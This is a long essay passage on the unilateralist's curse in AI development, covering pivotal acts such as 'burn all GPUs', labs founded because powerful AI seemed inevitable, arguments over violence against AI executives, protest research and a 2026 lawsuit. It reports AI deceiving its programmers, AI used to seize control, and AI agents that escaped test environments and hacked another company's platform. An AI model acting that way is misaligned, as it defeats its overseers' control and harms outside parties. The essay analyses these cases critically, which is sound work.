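Who votes matters a great deal when only a few AI companies are able to act. Suppose five companies could each begin a training run likely to set off an intelligence explosion, and the run's true value is −1. If the companies' errors were independent and unbiased, a majority would almost always reject the run. But if the industry selects for optimists, as Yudkowsky suspects, and this raised every company's estimate by 1, a majority would approve it half the time. Voting stops the most optimistic company from deciding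 for the rest, but it can't remove optimism they all share. Outside experts would probably share less of it, though many of the people who know the newest models best work for the companies that build them. The people affected include almost everyone alive, so in practice governments would have to vote on their behalf.

The working paper also raises the worry that the principle of conformity could make powerful groups more powerful. In its example of a cartel of mafia bosses, society is better off if each boss walks out whenever he thinks best than if they all learn to defer to the group.

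AI companies could settle matters that concern everyone by agreement among themselves. In September 2026 the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies made commitments about slowing AI down. Experts assess these commitments in the Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026). Two months later, in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argued against a different plan, which the blogger Scott Alexander wants to keep available. Under that plan the more careful companies would race ahead, use their lead to make powerful AI safer, and release it as late as their rivals allowed. Buterin thinks this is equivalent to openly seeking dominance, since in both cases a small group trusts itself to build powerful AI first on humanity's behalf.

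His objection is stronger against companies that agree to go ahead than against companies that agree to hold back. Governments and the public can later overrule a decision to hold back, but they may be unable to reverse a decision to go ahead if it causes a takeoff.

### Where institutions already do the work

Deferring to existing institutions avoids the need to choose a new set of voters. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts Bostrom and colleagues' argument but thinks that institutions already limit the curse in most areas of life. In his example, a researcher finds a promising malaria drug by computer and sees a warning of possible side effects. The researcher should almost certainly pass the drug on, because later stages of testing exist to catch dangerous drugs. Markets likewise rely on entrepreneurs who back ideas that most people think worthless. Most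 of these entrepreneurs fail, but society gains from the few who succeed. He expects that even geoengineering would go through long international negotiations before anyone began.

Armstrong thinks the curse matters most where such protection is missing, and he names three kinds of case. The first is tail risk, a small chance of an extreme disaster. Scientists who made flu viruses more dangerous to study them relied on safety reviews that were designed for ordinary research and often carried out by colleagues with similar priorities. People have little data on such disasters and must rely on theoretical models, so their estimates differ more widely. The second is weak regulation. In the 1920s, for example, governments had no effective way to stop companies from adding lead to petrol. The third is new technology, especially when a large company can give it to huge numbers of people before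 regulators respond. Armstrong says future AI, though not the AI of 2016, belongs to all three.

That future has largely arrived. Buterin points out that AI has gone from chatbots in 2024 to proving the Riemann hypothesis in 2026. Regulation has also grown, notably through the European Union's AI Act. But Sebastian Mallaby argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Trilemma + Open-Weight Proliferation + the “Singularity Delusion”* (2026) that US policymakers want to stay ahead of China, calm an anxious public and keep innovation alive, and that these aims conflict. He calls Washington's measures piecemeal and inadequate. Regulators also have no earlier takeoff to learn from, whereas drug testers can learn from many past failures.

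Even good national laws would not fully solve the problem. Bostrom and colleagues point out that if everyone defers to national law, the curse reappears between nations, because the country that judges a step most favourably is the most likely to allow it. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argue that restraint is the rational choice for both the United States and China. If they are right, an agreement between the two could solve much of the problem, but the argument alone doesn't bind either government.

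Regulation has therefore weakened one of Armstrong's three conditions without removing it, and has done little about the other two. Someone who obeys every law may still be the only person optimistic enough to act. In AI, following the principle of conformity requires either a higher bar for acting or a real effort to find out what others think.

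## The case for acting alone when time is short

A higher threshold for acting alone means missing some opportunities, and consulting others takes time. Someone who expects takeoff within months may be unwilling to accept the missed opportunities or the delay. Three arguments support acting alone in that position: that one actor must stop all the others, that a careful developer should build what somebody will build anyway, and that people who defied their peers have done a great deal of good.

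### One act to stop all the others

The argument for a pivotal act comes mainly from *AGI Ruin* (Yudkowsky, 2022), a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone. Yudkowsky first claims that AI will not stop at the human level. His example is AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that, after about a day of playing against itself, surpassed everything people had learned about the board game Go.

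He then argues that people must get a dangerously capable AI right on the first attempt, because nobody would survive a failure to learn from it, as engineers normally do. Developers can study weaker systems beforehand, but some problems, such as an AI that deliberately deceives its programmers, may appear only in stronger ones.

In his view, restraint by the leading developers doesn't solve this, because chips are everywhere and methods keep improving. He supposes that two years after one developer becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be too. If all the large developers held back, smaller ones would gain that ability later, unless both hardware and software progress stopped worldwide. Building only a weak, harmless AI doesn't solve the problem for a careful developer either, because a careless rival could build a dangerous one six months later.

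Yudkowsky concludes that whoever first controls a sufficiently powerful AI must use it to stop everyone else while few others have one. He calls this a "pivotal act", and his usual example is "burn all GPUs", in which microscopic machines find and destroy the chips that train and run AI. He says he doesn't advocate this and chose it to show roughly how powerful the AI would have to be. He also says nothing much milder would work, because nobody has found a way for an AI too weak to be dangerous to stop every rival. An AI able to perform a pivotal act could therefore also kill everyone, so its builders would have to keep it safe while it ran, as operators do with a nuclear reactor.

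He would accept an AI that did the job with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people, because he thinks everyone will die otherwise. Whether this sounds reasonable depends almost entirely on what one expects to happen if nobody acts. An action that is certain to end the danger but has a 50% chance of killing a billion people would cause 500 million deaths on average, counting only people alive today. Someone who thinks extinction is nearly certain expects about eight billion deaths from doing nothing, so the action looks far better. Someone who puts the risk of extinction at 5% expects about 400 million deaths from doing nothing, so the action looks worse.

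Yudkowsky's worry about rivals is a version of the curse. Once many developers can build a dangerous AI, the least cautious one decides for everyone, and a pivotal act would end that situation by force. But if several careful developers could each attempt one, the most confident would probably go first, and that developer is the most likely to have overestimated its control over its AI. Yudkowsky wrote *AGI Ruin* to explain why nobody was on course to have an AI safe enough for a pivotal act, not to encourage anyone to try one, and he has since called on governments to ban the technology.

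### What the plan does to the people who make it

The AI researcher Andrew Critch objected in *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022) that planning a pivotal act does harm long before anyone can carry it out. He had met at least a dozen people who seriously thought the first company with safe AI should shut down all the others by force, though he believed the leading companies did not think so.

Such a company might plan to hack its rivals, destroy their chips with tiny robots, turn the public against them or threaten them. It would have to hire people willing to treat the rest of the world as an adversary, and other organisations would be reluctant to work with it. As it grew, its staff would know one another less well, and they might suspect any colleague with more conventional opinions of wanting to abandon the plan. If the company obtained powerful AI, its staff would feel pressure to use it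 before competitors could shut them down or defend themselves, which would make a rash decision more likely.

Critch's follow-up, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), added that such employees would worry their own chief executive. A researcher willing to destroy other companies' property for the greater good might also act on a different idea of the greater good and secretly take a copy of the AI on a thumb drive. The company would then have a unilateralist situation among its own staff.

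Rivals would hear of the plan from people who changed jobs. Fearing for their property and even their physical safety, they would take more risks to build advanced AI first. The plan would therefore leave even less time, when the shortage of time was supposed to justify it. Critch offers no data for these predictions, but frightened competitors could plausibly behave this way.

He agrees that the world needs some way to stop runaway AI, and would like humanity to have devices that can disable computers with an electromagnetic pulse in an emergency. But he argues that this doesn't mean an AI company should build or use them. Before a company has AI powerful enough for a pivotal act, it will probably have other surprising capabilities. It could demonstrate these to influential outsiders who had not believed in them, and who could then help regulate the technology.

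John Wentworth, another AI researcher, asked why a demonstration would persuade governments when they had not banned gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous in order to study them. He thought banning that research should be easier, since everyone understands that plagues are frightening and no giant industry profits from it. Others replied that one example proves little, and that the United States had already treated AI differently by restricting exports of advanced chips to China.

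Later events favour Critch a little. In May 2025 President Trump ordered a suspension of federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research, though this is far from a worldwide ban. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) that its model Claude Mythos Preview showed how seriously AI now threatens cybersecurity, and that many policymakers have become more willing to act. He also worries that their first measures are at least a year behind the technology, which would not reassure someone who expects takeoff in eight months.

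Wentworth also complained that Critch had listed problems with acting alone without showing that persuading all the major governments was more likely to work. Wentworth thought it far less likely. But several people doubted that a pivotal act was feasible either. Governments would treat a company that had destroyed the world's chips as an enemy and rebuild the factories. To prevent that, the company would have to hold off every army and, in effect, govern the world. Sabotage is also rarely complete. Stuxnet, a computer worm widely attributed to the United States and Israel, destroyed perhaps a tenth of Iran's uranium centrifuges, even though its makers knew exactly which machines to target. A superhuman AI might do much better, but a more capable AI would also be more dangerous if its builders had made a mistake.

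As a compromise, one commenter suggested that nobody should found a company in order to perform a pivotal act, but that a careful team that finds itself able to perform one should do so if the risk of a fault in its own AI is smaller than the risk of waiting for somebody else's. The commenter asked whether there was any reason to expect teams to misjudge these risks systematically. The unilateralist's curse is one reason, because the team that acts first is likely to have underestimated the danger of its own AI.

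Critch instead proposes that many states and companies make the world safe piece by piece. For example, they would gradually secure the internet and install a network of devices to shut down computers that appeared to be running rogue AI. Yudkowsky replied that this sounded less frightening than burning GPUs only because it was vague. Somebody would have to monitor every computer in the world and decide what to do about countries that refused.

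Another participant in the discussion of *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* objected to Critch's wish to make ideas about pivotal acts disreputable. The participant argued that if such an act proved necessary, a team that had never felt able to discuss it would have to improvise one at the last minute. This argument supports discussing pivotal acts openly and well in advance, but because open discussion is a way of consulting other people, it gives little support to one company planning a pivotal act in private.

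The two sides also disagree about how sudden takeoff will be. Critch's piecemeal process suits a gradual takeoff, in which each small correction could make the next easier, but it would probably be unfinished when a sudden takeoff came.

### Building it because somebody will

Few people have seriously planned to burn the world's chips, but several have founded AI companies because they thought powerful AI was coming anyway. In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that it was almost definitely impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that if it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". The message appears in *OpenAI Email Archives*, which collects emails released by OpenAI and in a lawsuit between the two men. Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces more of it, including Altman's proposal for a "Manhattan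 Project for AI" whose technology would belong to the world through some sort of nonprofit. Rotblat had joined the original Manhattan Project for a similar reason.

OpenAI began later that year. A reader of the *OpenAI Email Archives* recalls that Greg Brockman, one of its founders, hoped it would enter the field "as a neutral group" and make people think about humanity winning instead of any one company. Tom's Hardware's *Musk's concerns over Google DeepMind AI dictatorship revealed in emails from 2016* quotes Musk as saying that DeepMind, which Google had bought, was causing him "extreme mental stress" because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy".

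Other emails, which OpenAI (2024) published in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*, show how this fear affected the new company's plans. In February 2016 Musk wrote that DeepMind's chance of succeeding within two or three years was probably more than 10%. He called for "a high sense of urgency" and said that it was far better to overestimate competitors than to underestimate them. Critch would later predict much the same reaction from a company that feared a rival's intentions. The advice may be sensible for a single firm, but if every firm follows it, each will overestimate how close the others are to success, and all of them will hurry.

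The founders' estimates of how much time they had were also unreliable. In July 2017 Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, wrote that within three years robotics should be completely solved and AI should prove a theorem that mathematicians had long failed to prove. Neither had happened by mid-2020. He was right about the direction of progress and the importance of computing power, and AI has since proved famous theorems. But anyone who had taken drastic action in 2017 because they believed only three years remained would have relied on a mistaken forecast.

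In the autumn of 2017 Musk demanded majority ownership and absolute control of a planned for-profit company, and the other founders refused because they thought giving one person such control would betray OpenAI's mission. He left the board in February 2018 and started a competitor, xAI, in 2023. Fortune (2023) reports that he had wanted OpenAI to be a counterweight to Google and later complained about what it had become. Amodei and six other former OpenAI researchers founded Anthropic in 2021. According to Dubach's *Two Anthropics* (2026), they started from the belief that powerful AI would arrive whether or not companies devoted to safety reached the front of the field.

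Anthropic calls its decision to build the technology "a calculated bet" that it is better to have "safety-focused labs at the frontier" than to leave that position to others. kouteiheika, a Hacker News commenter, quoted this passage and rejected it. The commenter objected to Anthropic's work with the US Department of Defense and thought the real danger was a few rich and powerful people keeping AI to themselves. So even a founder who judges their own caution correctly may mean something different by "safe" than many outsiders do.

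The argument holds only if one person's restraint makes almost no difference to whether powerful AI arrives, while that person's participation makes a large difference to how it arrives. These can both be true, for example if the first company to build it sets the standards for the rest. But a new company usually adds a competitor rather than replacing an existing one. Google didn't stop when OpenAI was founded, and OpenAI didn't stop when Anthropic was founded. Each new company also gave everyone else another reason to say that powerful AI was coming anyway.

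It also selects for optimists, as Yudkowsky suspects the whole industry does, because people who doubt their own caution have less reason to found such a company. Suppose that people's real caution and their errors in judging it are both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and that people found a company only if they believe they are at least one standard deviation more cautious than average. On average, the founders would believe they were about 1.8 standard deviations above the average, but they would really be about 0.9 above it. Roughly one in eight would be less cautious than average.

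So this form of the curse is milder than the one for leaking a secret. The people it selects are more careful than most, but by only about half as much as they think. Their extra care is enough only if it outweighs the harm an additional competitor does by speeding up the race, and founders have an obvious interest in underestimating that harm.

An outside check would help with this, but in their early plans OpenAI's founders kept control of the check themselves. In November 2015 Altman told Musk that OpenAI's bylaws would require the board's consent before anyone released technology that might endanger humanity. The board was to consist of Altman, Musk, Sutskever and two outsiders elected by majority vote, so the founders would have held three of the five seats.

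Amodei's 2026 proposal goes much further. He thinks that "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" may be only a year or two away and that legislation moves painfully slowly, but he still wants legislation rather than a decision by his company alone. The law would require independent testing of the most powerful models for dangers in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, and the government could block the deployment of any model that posed an unacceptable risk. Companies would no longer have the final say on whether they were being cautious enough. However, a veto over deployment might come too late if an intelligence explosion began inside a company before it released anything.

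The proposal is also an example of the best evidence for joining the race, which is the influence an AI company can have on lawmakers. Anthropic says it helped pass laws in California, New York and Illinois that require AI companies to be more open about safety, and lawmakers probably listen more closely to a company that builds the technology. Nobody knows how much of this influence Anthropic would have had as an outside critic, or how much its presence in the race has sped up its rivals.

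### What the mavericks of history prove

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* defends acting alone with a broader argument that doesn't mention AI. It begins with a concession by Bostrom and colleagues that, historically, it is not clear that universal conformity to their principle would have made the world better, because mavericks and dissidents often began what people now recognise as progress. In their 2013 working paper, they called it embarrassing that the principle seemed to require Galileo to obey the Catholic Church and stop arguing that the Earth goes round the Sun.

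The post's other examples include Ignaz Semmelweis, who urged doctors to wash their hands; Harriet Tubman, who led enslaved people to freedom; and Oskar Schindler, who saved Jews from the Nazis. It also points out that people already have plenty of reasons not to act alone. They fear punishment, they are loyal to their friends, and better ways of doing things are hard to find. So in most areas, another reason to conform would only slow progress.

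Several of these cases have little to do with the curse. Slave owners and Nazis were not pursuing the common good, so their opposition was no evidence that Tubman or Schindler had made a mistake. Galileo and Semmelweis are better examples because some of their opponents were probably sincere.

The post makes an exception for dangerous areas such as weapons technology, on the grounds that people understand the harms there and altruists acting alone are at most a minor factor. The hydrogen bomb article in *The Progressive* is a counterexample, since it revealed a weapons secret and was meant to benefit the public. AI fits the exception even less well, because the people who build it disagree widely about how dangerous it is.

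Bostrom and colleagues take Daniel Ellsberg's case more seriously. Ellsberg, a military analyst, gave newspapers the Pentagon Papers in 1971, a secret government history that showed how badly the Vietnam War was going. Many other people had access to the documents, and most of them presumably thought leaking would do harm. If Ellsberg had imagined a vote among them and followed the result, he would have kept quiet.

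One solution is to widen the electorate, since the American public and opponents of the war elsewhere might well have voted for publication. This seems right for Ellsberg, whose colleagues belonged to the institution that the papers embarrassed. But anyone can find some group that would probably agree with them. A would-be leaker should therefore choose the group before guessing how it would vote, and should have a reason for the choice, such as that the secret concerns how a government treats its own citizens. An AI company's employee could argue for a wider electorate when deciding whether to reveal that managers had hidden a failed safety test. That argument would be much harder to make for releasing the model itself, which could harm people who did not want it released.

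Bostrom and colleagues also suggest that the historical record of acting alone may look better than it was, because people remember successful mavericks more easily than failed ones, especially if the successes were rare but spectacular. Nobody has counted the successes and the failures, so this is a reason to distrust a list of heroes, but it doesn't prove that acting alone usually went badly.

Their other main reply is that the curse may once have offset excessive deference to authority. If older societies deferred too much, people who ignored the curse would have brought the amount of independent action closer to what was best, and removing the curse alone would have made things worse. Bostrom and colleagues think this matters less in modern science, which awards prizes for originality. The same is probably true of AI companies, whose investors reward moving first, but less true of their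 junior employees, who may lose their jobs for speaking out. The principle of conformity is therefore more useful to an AI company's founder than to a whistleblower there.

The working paper adds that humanity may simply have been lucky. A long run of good results would normally rule out luck, but not if the results were linked. Many people supported science and invention at different times, but together they may in effect have made one large bet that happened to turn out well.

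Even if the post is right about the record, most of it concerns actions people could have recovered from. If Semmelweis had been wrong about handwashing, hospitals would have lost some time and supplies. Armstrong notes that society often makes good use of individual errors by setting people against one another in courts, markets and universities. These systems work because bad ideas can lose. The mavericks also needed other people's cooperation. Galileo had to convince astronomers, and Ellsberg needed editors to print what he gave them. But a company can release a model's weights or begin a dangerous training run without convincing anyone else first.

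The historical record is also biased evidence about steps that could destroy civilisation, because only survivors can consult it. If each of a hundred steps had a 1% chance of destroying civilisation, it would have about a 37% chance of surviving them all. Its historians would then find no such disaster in the record, however great the danger had been. Smaller irreversible harms do appear in the record, and they are not reassuring. By 1858, people had brought rabbits to Australia dozens of times without harm, but a release the following year led to rabbits overrunning much of the country.

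One reader of the post made a similar objection, that acting alone is good "until it suddenly isn't". Another replied that people in every age could have said this about their inventions, from bronze to gunpowder. That is true, but if the inventor of the machine gun had not built it, someone else would have done so slightly later and the world would have been much the same, whereas a mistake with a superhuman AI might leave nobody to correct it.

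People who expect an imminent takeoff can reply that holding back may be as irreversible as acting. Stanislav Petrov's situation is the closest to theirs among the post's examples. In 1983 Petrov, a Soviet officer, had only minutes to judge a warning of American missiles. Raising the alarm might have started a nuclear war over a false warning, but silence might have been disastrous if the missiles were real. He decided that the warning was false and reported a malfunction.

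## The case for acting only through law

Yudkowsky denies that any private opponent of AI is in a position like that of Petrov, whose decision may have averted a nuclear war. He argues in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* that someone can be convinced that extinction is near and still have no reason to break the law, because no attack would prevent it. He published it in April 2026, after a man threw a firebomb at Sam Altman's house.

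### Why an attack would not stop AI

A superintelligence could kill people on the other side of the planet from the company that built it. Yudkowsky concludes that a ban achieves nothing unless it works everywhere, since a data centre in Iceland would be as dangerous as one next door. He said much the same to supporters of a proposed national ban on new data centres, who later added a provision against exporting AI chips to countries without similar rules.

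He also argues that AI progress doesn't depend on any one person or company. If Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, tried to shut it down, Google would replace him. If Google's founders ended all its AI research, the researchers would go to other companies. If a government ruined one AI company, its rivals would buy the chips it no longer needed, because Nvidia, the leading maker, already sells every chip it can produce.

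In most campaigns, results grow roughly in line with effort. Preventing one coal-fired power station, for example, slightly reduces global warming. Yudkowsky thinks AI is different. In his view, if 5% of AI research stopped, everyone would still die slightly later, rather than 5% of people surviving. The delay would be less than 5%, because research doesn't slow down in proportion to the number of researchers who leave.

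This is a strong argument against the idea that an attack could end the danger, but a weaker one against the idea that it could buy time. One reader of the essay pointed out that "doesn't help at all" and "helps less than peaceful action" are different claims, and Yudkowsky tends to write as if he had shown the first. But in his view a delay saves humanity only if governments use it to agree on a halt, so the case for an attack depends on whether it would make that agreement more or less likely.

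### Force that people can predict and avoid

Yudkowsky wants a treaty that would confine the chips used to train and run large AI systems to a limited number of internationally supervised data centres. He admits that the treaty would have to be backed by force, and his critics often treat his call for airstrikes on data centres that violate it as proof that he already accepts violence and is only quibbling about who commits it.

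Yudkowsky argues that lawful force, when it works properly, is predictable and avoidable. People know that if they pay their taxes, nobody will shoot them. The force comes from a few sources, such as a country, a state and a city, whose rules an ordinary person can learn. Even when a law is very unjust, people can stay out of danger by obeying it. They can't avoid private violence this way, because anyone might be an attacker and each attacker has different rules. Yudkowsky wants Altman to fear only the law, and wants the law to forbid everyone, including Altman, from building a superintelligence.

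A treaty also avoids the unilateralist's curse, because many people have to agree on it, whereas each private attacker decides alone.

One reader objected that predictable force and state force are not the same thing. In the English Civil War, Parliament drew its legitimacy from norms that the king was breaking, and many governments today use violence unpredictably. This is a fair objection to Yudkowsky's general theory, though he limits the theory to states that function well. It matters less for AI, because no private group, however principled, could inspect data centres in every country.

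A more serious difficulty is that governments may not agree on a treaty in time. Yudkowsky cites the control of nuclear weapons as a precedent. In the 1940s and 1950s, some people thought that only a world dictatorship could stop every country from acquiring them, yet treaties and inspections slowed their spread without one. Other readers replied that governments built that system after Hiroshima and the Cuban Missile Crisis, and that AI is worth far more commercially than nuclear weapons ever were. If takeoff is sudden, the first comparable AI disaster might leave no chance to respond. These are good reasons to doubt that a treaty will arrive in time, but they don't show that an attack would work better.

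### Does belief in extinction imply violence?

After the attack on Altman's house, some Silicon Valley figures accused AI's critics of inspiring political violence, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash* (2026). The accusation can be a causal claim or a logical one, and people often switch between the two.

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who writes the newsletter AI Panic, told Goldman (2026), in *Pause AI and Stop AI*, that when prominent people keep insisting extinction is imminent, "it should not be surprising when someone is driven to extreme action". Tech Policy Press's *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence* cites Ted Kaczynski, the Unabomber, who justified nearly twenty years of bombings by arguing that modern technology would lead to disaster. The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Will Be Met With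 Violence* condemns such attacks but predicts more of them from people who feel they have nothing to lose.

Some people argue that anyone who really believes AI will probably cause human extinction should logically support violence. Mowshowitz collected many examples in *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable* (2026). One person wrote that if Altman and other AI leaders will probably cause human extinction, "assassinations are clearly justified". Others called people who expect extinction cowards for not bombing data centres. Mowshowitz describes this argument as a trap, because those who endorse violence are treated as monsters whom the authorities must stop, while those who reject it are accused of not meaning what they say about extinction.

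A small calculation shows what the inference leaves out. Suppose that extinction has probability *e* if there is no worldwide halt, that a halt would remove the danger, and that states agree on one with probability *h*. The chance that humanity survives is then

1 − *e*(1 − *h*)

If an attack changes *h* by Δ, it changes the chance of survival by *e*Δ. Believing in doom means having a high *e*, which raises the stakes, but whether the attack helps or harms depends only on the sign of Δ. Suppose an attack would make a halt two percentage points less likely. Someone who puts *e* at 5% should expect it to lower humanity's chance of survival by 0.1 of a percentage point. Someone who puts *e* at 95% should expect it to lower that chance by 1.9 points, and so has nineteen times as much reason to refrain.

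Believing that AI will destroy humanity doesn't justify violence without a further premise, that an attack would make a halt more likely, and by more than the same person could achieve lawfully. Few of the critics state this premise, and some appear to reject it. RealClearMarkets' *From Discord to Molotov Cocktails* (2026) blames the attack on people convinced that computers will destroy humanity, but also calls it a "surely futile" way to stop AI. If the attack was futile, that belief gave the attacker no good reason to carry it out. Yudkowsky says he gets blank stares when he asks his opponents whether news of his arrest for attacking an AI company's headquarters would convince them that superintelligence would now never happen.

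Some accelerationists, who want AI to advance as fast as possible, mock their opponents for not being violent. He also takes these taunts as evidence that violence wouldn't work, reasoning that nobody urges an enemy to do something effective. This argument is weaker than his others, since many of the people taunting him probably just want to make him look insincere.

The critics have a point about high stakes. Someone who counts only lives saved will see a victim's death or a long prison sentence as small beside eight billion lives, so their decision whether to attack will depend almost entirely on their estimate of Δ, which nobody can measure. Suppose a million people expect extinction, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of wrongly concluding that an attack would help. If their errors are independent, there is a 63% chance that at least one person will do so. Yudkowsky is right that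 such beliefs don't justify violence, but Weiss-Blatt may therefore also be right that they will sometimes lead to it.

Yudkowsky thinks leaders have a duty to ask their followers to behave, which they do, but can't be expected to succeed every time given how common mental illness is. He doesn't think people should have to stop discussing a danger to everyone because of how one disturbed person might react. Mowshowitz concedes more. He wants campaigners to stop calling AI developers murderers or saying they brought violence on themselves, even if the campaigners believe it. But he defends plain statements of cause and effect, such as the claim that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence. This distinction seems reasonable, because a warning about what a technology would do is a claim that can be true or false, while calling developers murderers mainly encourages people to hate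 them.

### Wrong, or merely useless?

Mowshowitz rejects violence both because it is wrong and because it fails, and says it would be immoral "even if it were effective". Yudkowsky's essay mostly argues that it fails. He observes that a moral appeal would convince only some readers, whereas the argument that violence wouldn't work should convince all of them. He gives the analogy of a parent whose child has terminal cancer, who gains nothing by killing puppies, however certain the diagnosis.

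Some people found this chilling. One critic quoted by Mowshowitz wrote that if the only objection to violence is that it is less effective, then Yudkowsky's views justify any kind of violence. Even a sympathetic reader was uneasy about seeing long arguments that terrorism wouldn't work where they might have expected a loud statement that it is evil. Another reader thought the puppy comparison didn't fit, because an attacker would see Altman as helping to drive the race, not as irrelevant to it. This reader thought bombing nuclear power stations to prevent cancer would be a closer comparison.

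Mowshowitz replies that people emphasize that violence would fail because that point isn't obvious, whereas nearly everyone already agrees that violence is wrong. He thinks it absurd to treat people as would-be murderers because they gave one good reason for not killing and left out another. When asked whether he would endorse terrorism if it worked, Yudkowsky denied having said so and pointed to his old essay *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)*. It argues that people should keep certain rules even when breaking them looks justified, because they are so good at convincing themselves that their own wrongdoing serves the greater good.

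The argument that violence would fail probably works better on someone who has already set morality aside. But it is weak on its own, because it leaves each person to estimate what an attack would achieve, which brings back the unilateralist's curse. A flat rule against violence avoids this by forbidding an attack no matter how much good someone expects it to do.

The moral argument for acting only through law may also persuade more of the public than the practical one. *Moral Logics of Support for Nonviolent Resistance* describes a survey experiment with more than 5,000 people in 33 countries, who read about an imaginary protest movement, either violent or peaceful. Peaceful methods increased support mainly because people thought them right, and much less because they expected them to work.

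### What research on protest shows

Yudkowsky's point that executives are replaceable applies to attacks meant to remove someone. Some readers of the essay suggested that an attacker might instead hope to frighten other developers or show the public how serious the danger is. Yudkowsky replies that, statistically, nonviolent movements succeed more often, but the evidence for this is less solid than he implies.

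Orazani, Tabri and colleagues (2021), in *Social movement strategy (nonviolent vs. violent) and the garnering of third-party support*, combined 16 studies with 4,598 participants. Support for a movement was 0.25 standard deviations higher when it was peaceful than when it was violent, which is a modest difference. If support is normally distributed, a random person who has learned of a peaceful movement will be more supportive than one who has learned of a violent movement about 57% of the time.

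The 0.25 is the difference between peaceful and violent protest, though people sometimes quote it as the benefit of peaceful protest over no protest. Some of the studies also had a control group. Compared with that group, peaceful methods raised people's willingness to help by 0.17 standard deviations, which narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Violent methods changed it by −0.03, which is indistinguishable from zero. So the experiments don't show that violence reduces support for a movement, but they also give no sign that it increases support, and the argument for an attack depends on such an increase.

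There are several reasons to be cautious about applying these figures to AI. Published studies found larger effects than unpublished ones, which suggests that weaker results were less likely to be published. Many experiments used invented movements, and as Orazani and colleagues point out, people judging an invented movement know nothing of its history, including whether peaceful methods had already failed. *Third Parties Are Supportive of Social Movement's Use of Violence* (Orazani, Wohl and Leidner, 2023) reports four later experiments in which people were more willing to support violence if the movement had first tried peaceful methods without success. But most of the effects disappeared when participants learned that the violence might happen near them.

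Experiments on sympathy for a movement also do not measure the effects of intimidation, which can work even on people who hate the movement. But to work against AI development, intimidation would have to frighten developers in every country at once, including those under government protection, and it still would not put inspectors in the data centres.

Evidence from real protests is scarcer. *Do Protests Work?*, a review by a donor to the campaign group PauseAI US, concentrates on studies that compare places where it rained on the day of a protest with places where it didn't, since rain keeps people at home. Where it rained on the day of the conservative Tea Party protests in 2009, Republicans later received about one percentage point less of the vote, which suggests that the protests had helped them. A study of violent protests in the United States in the 1960s used the same method and found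 that they backfired, but that is only one study, and the review rates its quality as medium. *The Consequences of Violent and Nonviolent Black Lives Matter Protests* (2024) calls the wider evidence on whether violence helps or harms a movement inconclusive.

The best-known statistics come from *Why Civil Resistance Works*, Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan's book on twentieth-century campaigns. It found that peaceful campaigns facing a government crackdown were six times as likely to succeed as violent ones. Crabtree and Holbein (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for Peaceful Resistance?*, reanalysed the data and found misreported results and conclusions that changed under small, reasonable adjustments to the models. They see no clear basis for saying that peaceful campaigns are much more effective, but they also found no evidence that peaceful methods backfire. The dispute continues,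 and Chenoweth's *Data Projects* lists an August 2026 working paper with Stephan whose title describes the evidence as "surprisingly strong".

Chenoweth and Stephan's findings, even if right, are about mass resistance, which includes much more than marches. Chenoweth told PolicyCast, a Harvard podcast, that there is no evidence that peaceful protests succeed on their own. None of this research measures the chance of a treaty between rival powers. It is therefore a modest reason to prefer peaceful methods. A much stronger reason to reject private attacks on AI is that they couldn't produce a worldwide halt.

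The research also provides little evidence about peaceful lawbreaking, because Orazani and colleagues count blocking roads and peacefully occupying government buildings as nonviolent. Campaigners disagree about such tactics. Holly Elmore, who leads PauseAI US, told Goldman that she expelled the future founders of another group, Stop AI, because they wanted to use civil disobedience. Yudkowsky's argument doesn't settle this dispute, because someone who sits in a road is trying to persuade people and gives nobody reason to fear for their life.

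### Asking a court to stop it

On 12 November 2026, four nonprofit groups sued in San Francisco to stop the leading AI companies from developing or deploying new models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). Their *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI businesses.

The suit relies on a California law against unfair business practices. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) says the complaint calls five practices unlawful, including building superintelligence and letting AI systems improve themselves. Much of the complaint's evidence comes from the companies. It cites Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that the future with AI goes "really, really badly", and an incident in July in which hundreds of AI agents escaped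 from their test environments at OpenAI and hacked another company's platform. The plaintiffs take the threat of extinction seriously, and their complaint says "Defendants must be stopped", but they are seeking this through the courts.

A lawsuit is also less subject to the unilateralist's curse than most drastic steps. Any one group can start it, but no group can decide the outcome alone, because a judge hears the other side and a higher court can reverse the ruling. Some danger remains, because opponents of AI could file similar suits in many states and would need only one unusually receptive judge to win a temporary order. Unlike a firebombing, though, a mistaken order can be overturned on appeal.

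Even a complete victory would fall short of Yudkowsky's own standard, because the defendants are all American and an order against them would leave Chinese developers free to continue. A victory might still give Congress a reason to act. Swenson notes that the Democrats had just won control of Congress and were stressing the need to regulate AI, while President Trump had mostly encouraged the companies to police themselves.

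The rule of acting only through law also restricts companies less than their opponents. A company can take an enormous risk without breaking the rule, while its opponents have to wait for a court or a legislature to act. The day after the groups filed their suit, no judge had ruled and no company had filed a response.

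## Whether careful reasoners escape the curse

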